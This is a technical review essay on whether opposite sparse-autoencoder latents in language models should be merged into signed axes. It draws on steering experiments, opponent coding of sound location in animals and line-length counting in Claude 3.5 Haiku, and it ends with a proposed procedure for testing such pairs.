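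The first finding, that opposites do not point in opposite directions, has a simpler explanation. Opposites usually have a lot in common: happy and sad are both emotions. Suppose m is the direction for what they share, v is the direction for how they differ, and the two are perpendicular. Then

happy = m + v
sad = m − v

and the cosine similarity between happy and sad is

(|m|² − |v|²) / (|m|² + |v|²).

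If the shared and differing parts are equally long, the cosine is 0, the typical value for random directions. If the shared part is twice as long as the differing part, the cosine is 0.6. The cosine reaches −1 only when the two words have no shared part. A model could therefore have a signed axis v from sad to happy even if its "happy" and "sad" latents point in unrelated or even similar directions.

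Work on word meanings supports this. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that opposites often get similar vectors because they appear in nearly identical contexts, as in "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether words were synonyms or opposites. In Pythia, the two kinds of pair differed modestly in cosine similarity at the embedding layer but not in later layers, although trained classifiers could still recover the relation from the model's activations.

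Researchers therefore tend to construct a semantic axis by subtracting one opposite from the other. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), each of 28 axes is the average of ten differences between opposites, such as "good" minus "bad". In the equations above, subtracting sad from happy removes m and leaves 2v.

The forum study's steering trials weakly support the same conclusion. The researchers asked the model "How are you?" while adding or subtracting the decoder directions of one "happy" and one "sad" latent. GPT-4o compared 20 replies per condition with ordinary replies. The remaining replies in each row mixed the two moods.

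| Direction added | Happier | Sadder | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Sad | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Minus happy | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Minus sad | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Happy plus sad | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Happy minus sad | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Sad minus happy | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Subtracting the happy direction made few replies sadder, and subtracting the sad direction made few happier. So neither latent works as a signed mood axis by itself. The difference between them had the largest effect, both toward happy and toward sad, as expected if it isolates v. But that edit combined two directions, so its effect may have been larger because the edit was larger, and with 20 replies per condition, the rise from 8 sad replies to 12 could easily be chance. The trials also used only one prompt and one pair of latents.

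### Pushing a model both ways along one direction

Most steering research uses directions built from labeled examples, often by difference-in-means, instead of SAE latents. Adding such a direction should strengthen a trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait or produce its opposite. These experiments test whether a direction works as a signed axis when researchers already suspect it is meaningful.

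Sentiment can be steered in both directions, but unevenly. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) built a good-news direction in three small models from sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and neutral versions of them. Venkatesh then added or subtracted the same amount of this direction while the models processed 50 neutral sentences, and scored the effect by comparing the log-probabilities of warm and unenthusiastic reply words.

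| Model | Score rose when adding | Score fell when subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% of sentences | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92% | 84% |

The change grew steadily with the size of the push in all three models. A direction built from bad news had only a weak effect in the Qwen models, and its effect was strongly reversed in the Llama model.

Venkatesh doubts that good and bad news are two ends of one axis. Copying activations from an emotional sentence into a neutral one had its largest effect 14 to 27% of the way through the layers for bad news and 53 to 66% for good news. This may be because words such as "rejected" are easy to recognize early, in which case the two signals could still share one axis in later layers. The score also makes it hard to tell, because most of the words on its negative side ("okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received"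 and "sorry") are neutral. A lower score may therefore mean less congratulation rather than more sadness.

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a larger shift in both directions. Without steering, Gemma 3's continuations in 11 languages were mostly neutral. Positive steering made most of them positive, and negative steering moved them toward negative sentiment. The effect varied by model and language. The neutral starting point left room for sentiment to move both ways.

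Character traits are less symmetric. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B along persona vectors for six traits, including sycophancy, humor and passion. The method, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, compares a model's activations under prompts that encourage a trait with those under neutral prompts. A language model scored how coherent the replies were. Steering too far in either direction made the replies less coherent, but coherence fell sooner and more sharply when a trait was strengthened than when it was suppressed, for all six traits in both models.

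The asymmetry did not appear on every measure. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, worsened by similar amounts in both directions. MMLU scores hardly changed, even when the replies had stopped making sense. Researchers who used only those measures could have concluded that the steering was symmetric.

The asymmetry plausibly arises because one end of a persona vector is an extreme character and the other is the model's ordinary behavior. Izawa and colleagues likewise attribute the sharper collapse to pushing the model outside its usual range. The two ends are less unequal when a trait has a recognized opposite, as with extraversion and introversion. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses positive and negative pushes to reach both ends of such traits, and reports the same limit in each direction before the text turns into gibberish.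 But it does not compare the two directions in detail, so this is only weak evidence that traits with two named ends are more symmetric.

The model's default behavior also seems to matter for language. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) counted steering as successful if the output was in the target language and not too repetitive. Steering toward English succeeded more often than steering away from it in all eight combinations of model and language that involved English. Pairs without English showed no consistent advantage for either direction. English and another language have no natural zero between them, so the asymmetry more likely reflects which language the model produces by default.

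In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction for whether a gambling result was settled or only on paper barely worked as an axis. Without steering, Gemma labeled 14.0% of cases as settled. Steering by +100 raised this to 19.8%, and steering by −100 lowered it to 12.0%. The rise is more than twice the fall even on a log-odds scale, which allows for the fact that a low rate has less room to fall. The model's accuracy stayed near chance, and a duplicated instruction in the prompts makes the figures less reliable. Negative steering did not clearly reverse the model's betting behavior either.

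A direction can also have a steady effect when added or subtracted, but with the wrong sign. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied directions in the outputs of single attention heads. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking answers, with an answer that showed the trait scoring higher than one that did not 97% of the time. Yet adding more of this direction made the model favor wealth-seeking answers less, and subtracting it made the model favor them more. They found similar reversals in Gemma 3 12B and Olmo 3 7B.

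The reversal seems to begin before the model writes anything. When Torop and colleagues added one of these reversed directions, later attention heads that also detected the trait tended to respond as if it were absent. The team chose the strongest cases, so the results do not show how common reversals are. Nobody has established whether SAE latents behave the same way. If they do, a researcher could correctly identify the two ends of an axis from the texts that activate each side of a pair and still predict the axis's effect on the output backwards.

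## Signed quantities coded by many tuned units

Tests of opposite pairs assume that each unit covers one direction of a signed quantity. In a tuned code, each unit responds most to its own preferred value, so the units are not divided by direction. Animals use both codes for the signed difference in when a sound reaches the two ears.

A sound from the right reaches the right ear first, and a sound from straight ahead reaches both ears together. The difference in arrival time is called the interaural time difference, or ITD, and is positive here when the right ear leads. Its sign gives the side the sound is on, and its size shows how far to that side. The largest possible ITD depends on the width of the head and is about 690 microseconds in humans and 120 in gerbils.

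### The owl's map and the mammal's two channels

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain measures interaural time differences (ITDs) with neurons that fire most when signals from the two ears arrive together. Suppose the signal from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer to reach one of these neurons than the signal from the left. That neuron fires most when the sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, because the internal delay cancels the difference. Other neurons have other delays, so the most active neuron identifies the ITD.

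Studies of birds and crocodiles support this model, according to *A novel concept for dynamic adjustment of auditory space*. Each neuron in these animals prefers a narrow range of directions, and neighboring neurons prefer neighboring directions, forming a map. The evidence comes from fairly high-pitched sounds, above 3 kHz in barn owls and 1 kHz in chickens, according to *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis*.

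Recordings from mammals fit the model less well. *A neural code for low-frequency sound localization in mammals* (McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer, 2001) reported that midbrain neurons tuned to low frequencies responded most at long ITDs. In small mammals, many of these preferred ITDs are longer than the head can produce, so neurons tuned to them would be useless in a map. But each neuron's response curve was steepest close to an ITD of zero, so a small movement of a sound near the midline changes the firing rate a lot, even in neurons that never reach their peak.

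Stecker, Harrington and Middlebrooks (2005), in *Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations in the Auditory Cortex*, found a similar pattern in recordings of 963 units from anesthetized cats. They played bursts of noise from loudspeakers all around the animal. Most units responded best to sounds far to one side, usually the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and their responses changed most sharply with location near the midline. An individual unit's responses could distinguish left from right but often could not distinguish locations on the same side.

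Stecker and colleagues proposed that the brain subtracts the activity of one broad population from that of the other. To test this, they fitted a simple decoder to responses at one loudness and applied it to responses at another. When the decoder used only one population, changing the loudness shifted the estimated direction of the sound. Estimates based on the difference between the two populations were much less biased, though they tended to be too close to the center. Subtraction thus removes much of the effect of loudness, just as it removes shared noise in a push-pull pair.

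This account does not easily explain why damage to one side of the auditory cortex mainly impairs the localization of sounds on the opposite side. If each hemisphere held one channel, damage to either should disrupt localization everywhere. Stecker and colleagues therefore proposed that each hemisphere contains both channels. But then the healthy hemisphere would be able to locate sounds on both sides, which does not match the observed impairment either. To explain the impairment, they speculated that each hemisphere guides behavior toward only one side.

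### Why head size and sound frequency matter

Nicol Harper and David McAlpine argued in 2004 that the best code depends on what fraction of a sound wave's cycle the largest ITD covers. A 500 Hz tone repeats every 2,000 microseconds, so a gerbil's largest ITD is only 6% of a cycle. Suppose a neuron's response follows a cosine between 0 and 1. If it peaks at an ITD of zero, its response stays between 0.96 and 1 for every ITD the gerbil's head can produce, and equal ITDs to the left and right produce the same response. If it peaks a quarter of a cycle away, at 500 microseconds, its response rises from 0.32 to 0.68 as the sound moves from one side to the other. Two groups of these neurons, one preferring each side, are therefore a good solution.

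In a human, the largest ITD is 35% of the same cycle. The neuron that peaks at 500 microseconds responds equally to ITDs of 310 and 690 microseconds, so one slope does not cover the range. Neurons with other preferred ITDs can resolve the ambiguity. The argument also fits the owl, since a cycle at 3 kHz lasts only 333 microseconds.

Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, tested the theory in five species. The theory predicts two opposed groups of neurons with preferred ITDs beyond the natural range when the largest natural ITD is less than about 12% of a cycle. Between about 12% and 50%, it predicts a group centered on zero and, at somewhat higher frequencies, two opposed groups inside the natural range. Above about 50%, it predicts that preferred ITDs are spread evenly.

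| Species | Largest ITD (microseconds) | Frequency at which it reaches 12% of a cycle | Preferred ITDs outside the natural range, below that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 Hz | 86% |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 Hz | 82% |
| Guinea pig | about 300 | 369 Hz | 73% |
| Cat | about 300 | 387 Hz | 73% |
| Macaque | about 500 | 209 Hz | 65% |

The low-frequency prediction held in all five species. In macaques, the distribution also changed with frequency roughly as predicted, and above 1,000 Hz it did not differ significantly from an even spread. The evidence for the intermediate patterns is weaker. One test in cats used only 14 values, and the macaques lacked a central group that the theory predicted at 800 to 1,000 Hz. The 1,280 macaque values also came from 248 neurons, so they were not fully independent.

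An opponent code and a tuned code are therefore similar in that both use neurons with preferred ITDs. These preferences fall into two groups when the range of ITDs is narrow compared with the width of the response curves.

### Where the dispute stands

Subtraction cancels the effect of loudness only if loudness adds the same amount to both channels. Suppose the channels respond with 6 and 2, and a quieter sound halves both responses to 3 and 1. The difference falls from 4 to 2, so the side is still correct but the sound seems closer to the midline.

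Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019), in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*, tested ten listeners for this effect and found that, near the threshold of hearing, they placed quieter sounds closer to the midline. A two-channel model based on macaque recordings predicted the shift, but a map model based on owl recordings did not. This favors a code based on firing rates, although a tuned code in mammals need not respond to quiet sounds as an owl's does. Encke and Dietz (2022), in *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans*, also found that a two-channel model explained 98% of the variance across eight studies of how people detect sounds in noise.

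Recordings from ferrets suggest that many units tuned to different directions represent sound location, rather than two opposed channels. *Neurons in primary auditory cortex represent sound source location* (Wood, Town and Bizley, 2019) reports recordings made while the animals judged whether one sound came from the left or right of another. Most units preferred the opposite side, as in cats, but their preferred directions were spread across that side. Decoders that used the pattern of activity across units outperformed two-channel decoders. The pattern decoders had an advantage, however, because two-channel decoders sum the activity of units and so lose any information in the differences between them. The result shows that the pattern contains more information about location, but not whether later brain areas use it. According to *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*,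 the question remains open because nobody knows whether the auditory system sums the activity of many cells or keeps track of which cells are active.

More recent work supports a role for both codes. Undurraga, Luke and colleagues (2024), in *The neural representation of an auditory spatial cue in the primate cortex*, measured brain activity in people as the ITD increased. The results fit well with a model in which preferred ITDs fall within a narrow range that depends on frequency, and their distribution resembled that of macaques after scaling for head size. Leibold and Groß (2025), in *A mammalian inferior colliculus model for sound source separation*, show how one code could become the other. In their model, two brainstem populations each send only their summed activity to the midbrain. Midbrain neurons combine the two signals with different weights, which give them different preferred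 ITDs. A recording at one stage of a pathway may therefore be weak evidence of the code used at the next.

### How a language model tracks line length

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a language model trained on them has to predict where each line breaks. It receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it must count the characters since the last break and compare that count with the width of earlier lines. The line should break when a signed quantity, the number of characters remaining minus the length of the next word, is negative.

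Anthropic researchers first published a study of this task in October 2025. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku with a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten features tracked the number of characters so far. For example, one fired at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Two of the ten were active at most counts. The ranges widened as the count rose. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features with place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

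The ten features lie along a curve. The team averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. A linear fit also predicted the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who tried only a linear fit could wrongly conclude that the model stores the count on a single axis. The curve gives better resolution because it can keep the vectors similar in length and separate them by direction. On a single axis, 150 distinguishable values would need a very large range of vector lengths.

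Interventions showed that the model uses this representation. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the one for another count changed the model's prediction of a line break. Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The model compares the count with the line width using attention heads. A head scores each earlier token by taking the inner product of two vectors, one from the current token and one from the earlier token. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, the inner product would multiply them. A count of 60 on a 150-character line would then score higher (9,000) than a count of 45 on a 50-character line (2,250), even though only the second count is near its limit.

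Positions on a curve avoid the problem. In an idealized version, the count has an angle a on a circle and the width has an angle b. If the head rotates the count by an angle δ, the inner product is

cos(b − a − δ),

which is largest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After one head's transformation, each count aligned almost perfectly with a slightly larger width.

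One head is not enough to tell how many characters remain, since the clearest example gave similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads, whose offsets differ much as the internal delays of Jeffress's neurons do. The result needs fewer dimensions than the original count, with two capturing 92% of the variation in characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range of characters remaining, which resembles the effect of a narrow range of ITDs.

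In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't, so the signed difference has a single direction after all. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The features around this decision look like an opponent pair, though each belongs to a larger family and they are opposites only in some respects. "Break predictors" fire when the next word is too long to fit, and "break suppressors" fire when it just fits. In one example of each, the predictor made a line break more likely and the suppressor made it less likely, but both made long tokens less likely. Subtracting one activation from the other would keep their opposite effects on the line break but hide their shared effect on long tokens.

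### Circles, curves and groups of more than two

In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) lists circular, straight and helix-like representations of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues describe similar curves for colors, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century.

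Merging latents in opposite pairs can fail in two ways on such shapes. If an SAE had one latent for each month, evenly spaced around a flat circle, opposite months such as January and July would have a cosine similarity of −1, and merging them would produce six signed axes. Each axis would be a valid coordinate, but the axes would not show that all 12 latents describe one cycle. With seven latents for the days of the week, no two would be exact opposites, although the most nearly opposite pairs would still have a cosine similarity of −0.90.

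A curve that bends through more dimensions may have no opposite pairs at all. For a simple circular curve in five dimensions, the cosine similarity between two points separated by an angle Δ is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5.

The similarity starts at 1, falls to −0.25 when the points are about 104 degrees apart, and rises to +0.2 on the far side of the circle. The line-length features alternate in the same way. Neighbors have positive similarities, features further apart have negative ones, and features further apart still have positive ones again. A search for antipodal pairs would probably leave most of the ten features without partners and miss the variable they share. The number left without partners depends on the balance between neighboring features, which point in similar directions.

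A grouping method therefore has to allow more than two members and look for features that fire together, since neighbors in a tuned code regularly do, whereas the two halves of a rectified opponent pair never do. Overlap alone is not enough, because unrelated features can also fire together. Gurnee and colleagues understood what the features did only after testing them on text with known line widths. T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, also reports features with hill-shaped responses to position, and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

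The groups may be fairly stable, since crosscoders of three sizes learned line-length features with very similar ranges, unlike the dense SAE latents that changed with the random starting point. But some features split further, such as three that all covered roughly 20 to 45 characters and activated on different line widths. A method that grouped features only by the character counts that activate them would lose that distinction. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by hand and call for methods that discover such structures automatically.

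### Negative numbers

Negative numbers would be the most direct test of how language models represent sign, but little published work appears to address them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), for example, visualizes the representations of numbers from 0 to 999.

*Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight pretrained models on problems of the form a − b. Most of the models did well when the answer was positive and failed when it was negative, often because they left out the minus sign. On problems with negative answers, OLMo-2-32B scored 14%, or 97% if the sign was ignored. Gemma 2 9B scored 1%, and only 25% with the sign ignored, so it often got the size wrong too. After five worked examples, its score ignoring the sign reached 96%, while its score counting the sign fell to 0%. Versions trained to follow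 instructions scored between 88% and 100%.

The models still represented the minus signs they left out of their answers. Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final layer of three models to predict whether the answer should be negative, and all three classifiers were at least 99% accurate. This was an easy test for Gemma and Qwen, whose problems used only single digits.

A linear classifier could succeed with a single signed axis, an opponent pair or a tuned code, so its accuracy does not show which one a model uses. The errors suggest that the models may instead store the size of the answer separately from its sign. A U-shaped cell paired with an ON cell would do something similar. But a model writes the minus sign separately from the digits, so it could also drop the sign at the output stage, whatever its internal code.

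An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the answer from −9 to 9 and recording which latents fire. In an opponent pair, one latent would fire more strongly as the answer rose above zero, and the other as it fell below zero. In a tuned code, each latent would fire most strongly near a particular answer and more weakly on either side. A separate code for size would have latents that respond equally to −7 and 7.

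## Whether to merge pairs before judging what a model represents

Merging an antipodal pair replaces its two activations, a₁ and a₂, with one signed value, v = a₁ − a₂. If the decoder directions are exactly d and −d and the latents never fire together, v is enough to recover both activations and the SAE's reconstruction. Merging such a pair loses no information, but it can still change what a researcher concludes about the model.

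### Five judgments that merging can change

Merging pairs reduces the feature count much more in some SAEs than in others. At the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, roughly 105 of 16,384 latents are dense. If every one of them had a partner, merging would halve the number of dense latents but shrink the whole dictionary by only 0.3%. In the signed SAE that Wieciech and colleagues trained on SmolLM3-3B's MLP output, 76.7% of latents used both signs, so the SAE has 16,384 features if we count each latent once and about 29,000 if we count its positive and negative sides separately.

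Merging an ideal pair does not change the number of features active on each token, because only one member of the pair fires at a time. But it does raise firing frequency. Two latents that each fire on 6% of tokens become one axis active on 12%, above the usual 10% cut-off for a dense latent. A study that excludes dense latents could therefore reach different results before and after merging.

Merging can also affect whether a researcher decides that a model lacks a concept. Someone who searches the labels for "pressure too low" will miss it if a merged axis is labeled only "pressure too high". Without merging, the researcher might conclude that the model represents only high pressure because the SAE learned only that half of the axis, which Zhu and colleagues argue can happen in conventional SAEs.

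A dictionary is not a complete list of what a model represents, whether or not its pairs are merged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a decoder cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, about twice the larger SAE's rise of 0.293. The smaller SAE had failed to capture information that was present in the model's activations.

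Dorrell describes another way an SAE can miss a concept. Suppose one latent fires on dogs and another only on labradors. This is not optimal under the SAE's objective, because the labrador latent never fires without the dog latent. Training instead favors a separate latent for each breed, or a "dog" latent that does not fire on labradors. A missing or incomplete "dog" latent is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent dogs. A classifier trained on the model's own activations would be a better test.

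Researchers usually label a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly. After a pair is merged, ranking examples by the size of v can leave out one side. If the positive side reaches 20 and the negative side only −6, the strongest examples may all be positive, and the label will then describe only half of the axis. Taking examples from each end avoids this problem, but the label can still depend on which kind of text the examples come from. One latent that Dorrell examined responds to islands and beaches in web text, and to nested indentation in computer code.

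Comparing two SAE dictionaries requires deciding whether opposite directions count as a match. Leask and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and every decoder direction in the other SAE. They called a latent novel if its highest similarity was below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2). Because this comparison keeps the sign, a latent along −d is novel to a dictionary that has only d. With absolute cosine similarity, it would count as a match. The table shows when each rule correctly classifies a latent along −d.

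| What the other dictionary has | Novel by signed cosine? | Novel by absolute cosine? | Can that dictionary already represent −d? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-negative latent along d | Yes | No | No |
| Non-negative latents along d and −d | No | No | Yes |
| A signed latent along d | Yes | No | Yes |

The signed rule fails for the signed dictionary, and the absolute rule fails when a non-negative dictionary covers only half of the axis. Merging pairs first and recording which sides each dictionary covers gives the right answer in all three cases.

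Dense latents have to be compared by the subspace they span, because SAEs trained from different starting points can learn different latents within the same subspace. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers in Gemma 2 2B. Layers 0 to 4 largely shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 shared another, while the last few layers differed from both. Merging opposite pairs doesn't change this comparison, because two opposite latents span the same line as one.

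The most obvious use for merging is monitoring. A monitor that watches only the "too high" latent cannot detect pressure that is too low. In a test with simulated sensors, Wieciech and colleagues used one signed value per latent but set a separate threshold for each side from normal data. Their detector produced one score for high deviations and another for low ones, based on the largest deviation in any latent. An earlier version added up the deviations of all 512 latents and caught only about 67% of the abnormal readings, probably in part because the combined deviations of many normal latents obscured the abnormal one. The non-negative SAEs in this test performed near chance, but the team did not subtract one latent from its partner when scoring them, so the comparison does not show how well a merged pair would do.

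Averaging a signed value over a text can hide activity, because positive and negative values cancel. If v is +5 on half the tokens and −5 on the other half, its average is 0, the same as if v had been 0 on every token. The two separate latents would each average 2.5.

### The case for merging

Wieciech and colleagues argue that a pair of opposite latents takes up two places in a dictionary but reconstructs nothing that one signed latent could not. They also think using a pair can split a coherent direction into two units that never fire together. Zhu and colleagues add that steering a model often requires moving both ways along an axis. Both teams propose training signed dictionaries rather than merging the latents of an existing SAE, so their reconstruction and steering results support merging only indirectly.

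The most direct evidence comes from synthetic data in which Wieciech and colleagues knew the true signed axes. For each axis, they picked the non-negative latents that best matched its two directions and, in effect, subtracted one activation from the other. They calculated, separately for positive and negative values, the factor that would scale this estimate correctly. The table shows how far the factor was from 1 on average, so 0 is perfect.

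| SAE | Latents | Scale error, positive values | Scale error, negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, scored in pairs | 256 | 0.43 | 3.09 |
| Gated, scored in pairs | 256 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Signed and gated | 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Merged pairs from the gated SAE were almost as accurate as signed latents. Pairs from the ReLU SAE were much less accurate, especially for negative values, though their accuracy on negative values varied widely between runs. The ReLU SAE's shrinkage probably removed proportionally more from negative values, which tended to be smaller in magnitude in this data. Subtracting one latent from the other can therefore produce an axis whose two sides have different scales. The pairs were also chosen using the true axes, which are unknown in a language model.

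### The case for keeping latents apart

One objection to merging is that the two latents in a pair are often unequal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes pairs of opposite latents that often appeared among the ten densest in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The paper suggests that this comes from a failure of optimization, in which the denser latent sometimes fires when it should not and the other fires to cancel the error. If so, the less dense latent has no meaning of its own, and calling the pair a signed variable would be wrong.

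A supporter of merging could reply that subtraction gives the right answer in this case. If the denser latent fires at 3 when the correct value is 1, and its partner fires at 2, then v = 3 − 2 = 1. Whether this happens is easy to check, because a latent can cancel its partner's error only if both fire on the same token. The pairs in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* never fired together, so cancellation cannot explain them.

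Partners can also differ when both have a meaning, much as ON and OFF cells differ in size and sensitivity. In the signed SAEs of Wieciech and colleagues, the median scale was nearly the same on both sides, differing by at most 0.05. But the two sides of an individual latent could still differ greatly in scale, and similar scales do not show that the two sides have similar meanings.

The best-supported objection is that the two sides of a pair usually have unrelated meanings, since blinded judges rarely found opposites in the pairs they examined. Wieciech and colleagues accept this result and now describe signed latents mainly as a way to save capacity and to control a model in two directions. They no longer expect most of them to be axes that people can name. On this view, merging a pair can make a reconstruction more compact whatever its sides mean, but reporting what the model represents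 requires separate evidence about meaning.

Some pairs in Gemma 2 2B seem to change meaning between texts, which is a weaker objection to merging. Keeping the latents separate does not solve this problem, because each latent's meaning changes too. Merging may even help, because a change of subject then appears as one value changing sign.

### Explaining the split before interpreting it

Dorrell asks which patterns an SAE's objective would produce regardless of what its latents mean. Opposite pairs are one such pattern, so opposite meanings aren't needed to explain them. Dorrell argues that researchers can't tell whether networks really store concepts as directions until they have tools to separate what the SAE imposes from what the network contains.

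This explains why a line has two latents, but not what the model stores on the line, so it does not settle whether to merge them. A researcher who labels the two latents first can easily invent a contrast to connect them. It is safer to first establish that the SAE would split any such line, then ask how the model uses the line as a whole. A direct check is to train a signed SAE on the same activations and see whether the pair disappears.

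If Leask and colleagues are right that SAEs do not provide a single correct list of features, merging also cannot restore one. They define a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The latents missing from smaller SAEs show that those SAEs are incomplete. To test whether a large SAE's latents can be broken down, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents.

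The meta-SAE represented each latent with about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, the meta-latents for an Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people and Germany. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Still, a language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

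In larger SAEs, sparsity favors combining features in this way. A dictionary can describe three colors and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire for each object. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to fire. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the SAE size that suits their task, and the decision to merge pairs should depend on the task too. A merged dictionary is more useful for studying how far a value lies from its reference than for studying which concepts a model distinguishes.

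A meta-SAE might also find signed axes that a search for opposite directions would miss. Latents for "happy" and "sad" might not point in opposite directions, because both may contain a component for emotion in general. A meta-SAE that allowed negative values could describe both latents with that shared component and one signed component for the difference between them.

### Methods that already merge or group latents

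When Sun and colleagues measured how much certain dense latents affect the entropy of a model's predictions, they merged antipodal pairs informally, reporting only one latent from each pair to avoid redundancy. This was reasonable because their intervention acted on the whole line through a latent's decoder direction, and two exactly opposite latents share that line. If they had switched off each latent's activation instead, they would have needed to test the two latents separately.

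The stitching method of Leask and colleagues connects latents from SAEs of different sizes when the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is above a threshold. It then replaces each connected group from the smaller SAE with its counterpart from the larger one. On average, these replacements improved reconstruction and reduced the number of active latents. Because the method connects only latents that point in similar directions, two opposite latents would normally end up in different groups.

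The unlearning test in SAEBench treats ordinary latents as if they had a negative side. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the test selects latents related to hazardous biology and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It measures how much of that knowledge the model loses while keeping nearly all of its general ability. Setting a latent to −5 adds the same vector that an exactly opposite latent would add by firing at 5. If that opposite latent responds to an unrelated concept, the intervention may introduce that concept. Looking up a latent's partner could therefore help researchers predict side effects, even if they don't want to merge pairs.

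### A procedure for deciding

The steps below combine tests from several of these studies. They are not an established standard, and any cut-offs are matters of judgment.

1. Look for two latents that are each other's closest opposite in both encoder and decoder directions. Record the two cosines separately, because their product can hide an imbalance: cosines of −1 and −0.9 give the same score as two of about −0.95. Count how often the latents fire together.
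2. Calculate v = a₁ − a₂ and correct the scale of each side if necessary. Record the residual stream's component along the shared axis as well, since it has no dead zone around zero.
3. Move that component in small, even steps across its natural range and measure the model's output at each step. For a signed variable, the effect should continue in the same direction through the reference value. If both ends change the output in the same way, the model may be using the size of the value and not its sign.
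4. Collect strong and weak examples for each side, and ask judges to describe them without knowing which side is which. Mix in random pairings as controls. Compare the sides within single texts too, because some contrasts may hold only there.
5. Push the model toward each side in texts where neither latent is active. Lowering an active "pressure too high" signal may only remove it. Pushing a neutral text the same way should produce signs of low pressure if the axis is really signed.
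6. Merge the pair only for the uses that the results support, and keep the activations, examples and labels of both latents so that others can undo the merge.

Latent activations alone cannot show whether an effect changes smoothly through zero. In the signed SAEs that Wieciech and colleagues trained on language models, the median dead zone was 6.7 to 11.7 standard deviations wide, measured on the value that decides whether a latent fires. When a latent left this zone, its activation typically jumped to between 19% and 66% of its usual active strength. A plot of v would therefore show a flat stretch and two jumps even if the model's own variable changed smoothly. When they intervened on latents, the rank correlation between a latent's value and its effect averaged 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the setting. This is good evidence that the effects usually run in one direction, but they tested only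 seven values per latent, so a bend near zero would be easy to miss.

Judges rarely found opposites, so many pairs will probably pass the tests of geometry and effect but fail the test of meaning. Such a pair can still be used as a single control with two separate labels. Running every step on thousands of latents would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with pairs that fire often or matter for a particular conclusion.

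### What merging discards at a score of 0.9

An antipodality score of about 0.9, which most of the densest latents in Gemma 2 2B exceed, sounds close to perfect. Suppose a pair scores exactly 0.9 and its encoder and decoder cosines are equal. Each cosine is then −√0.9, or about −0.95, so the two directions are 18 degrees short of exact opposites. In the plane that contains them, we can write the decoder directions as

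d₁ = (1, 0)
d₂ = (−0.949, 0.316).

About 32% of the second direction's length lies off the first latent's axis, which is 10% of its squared length.

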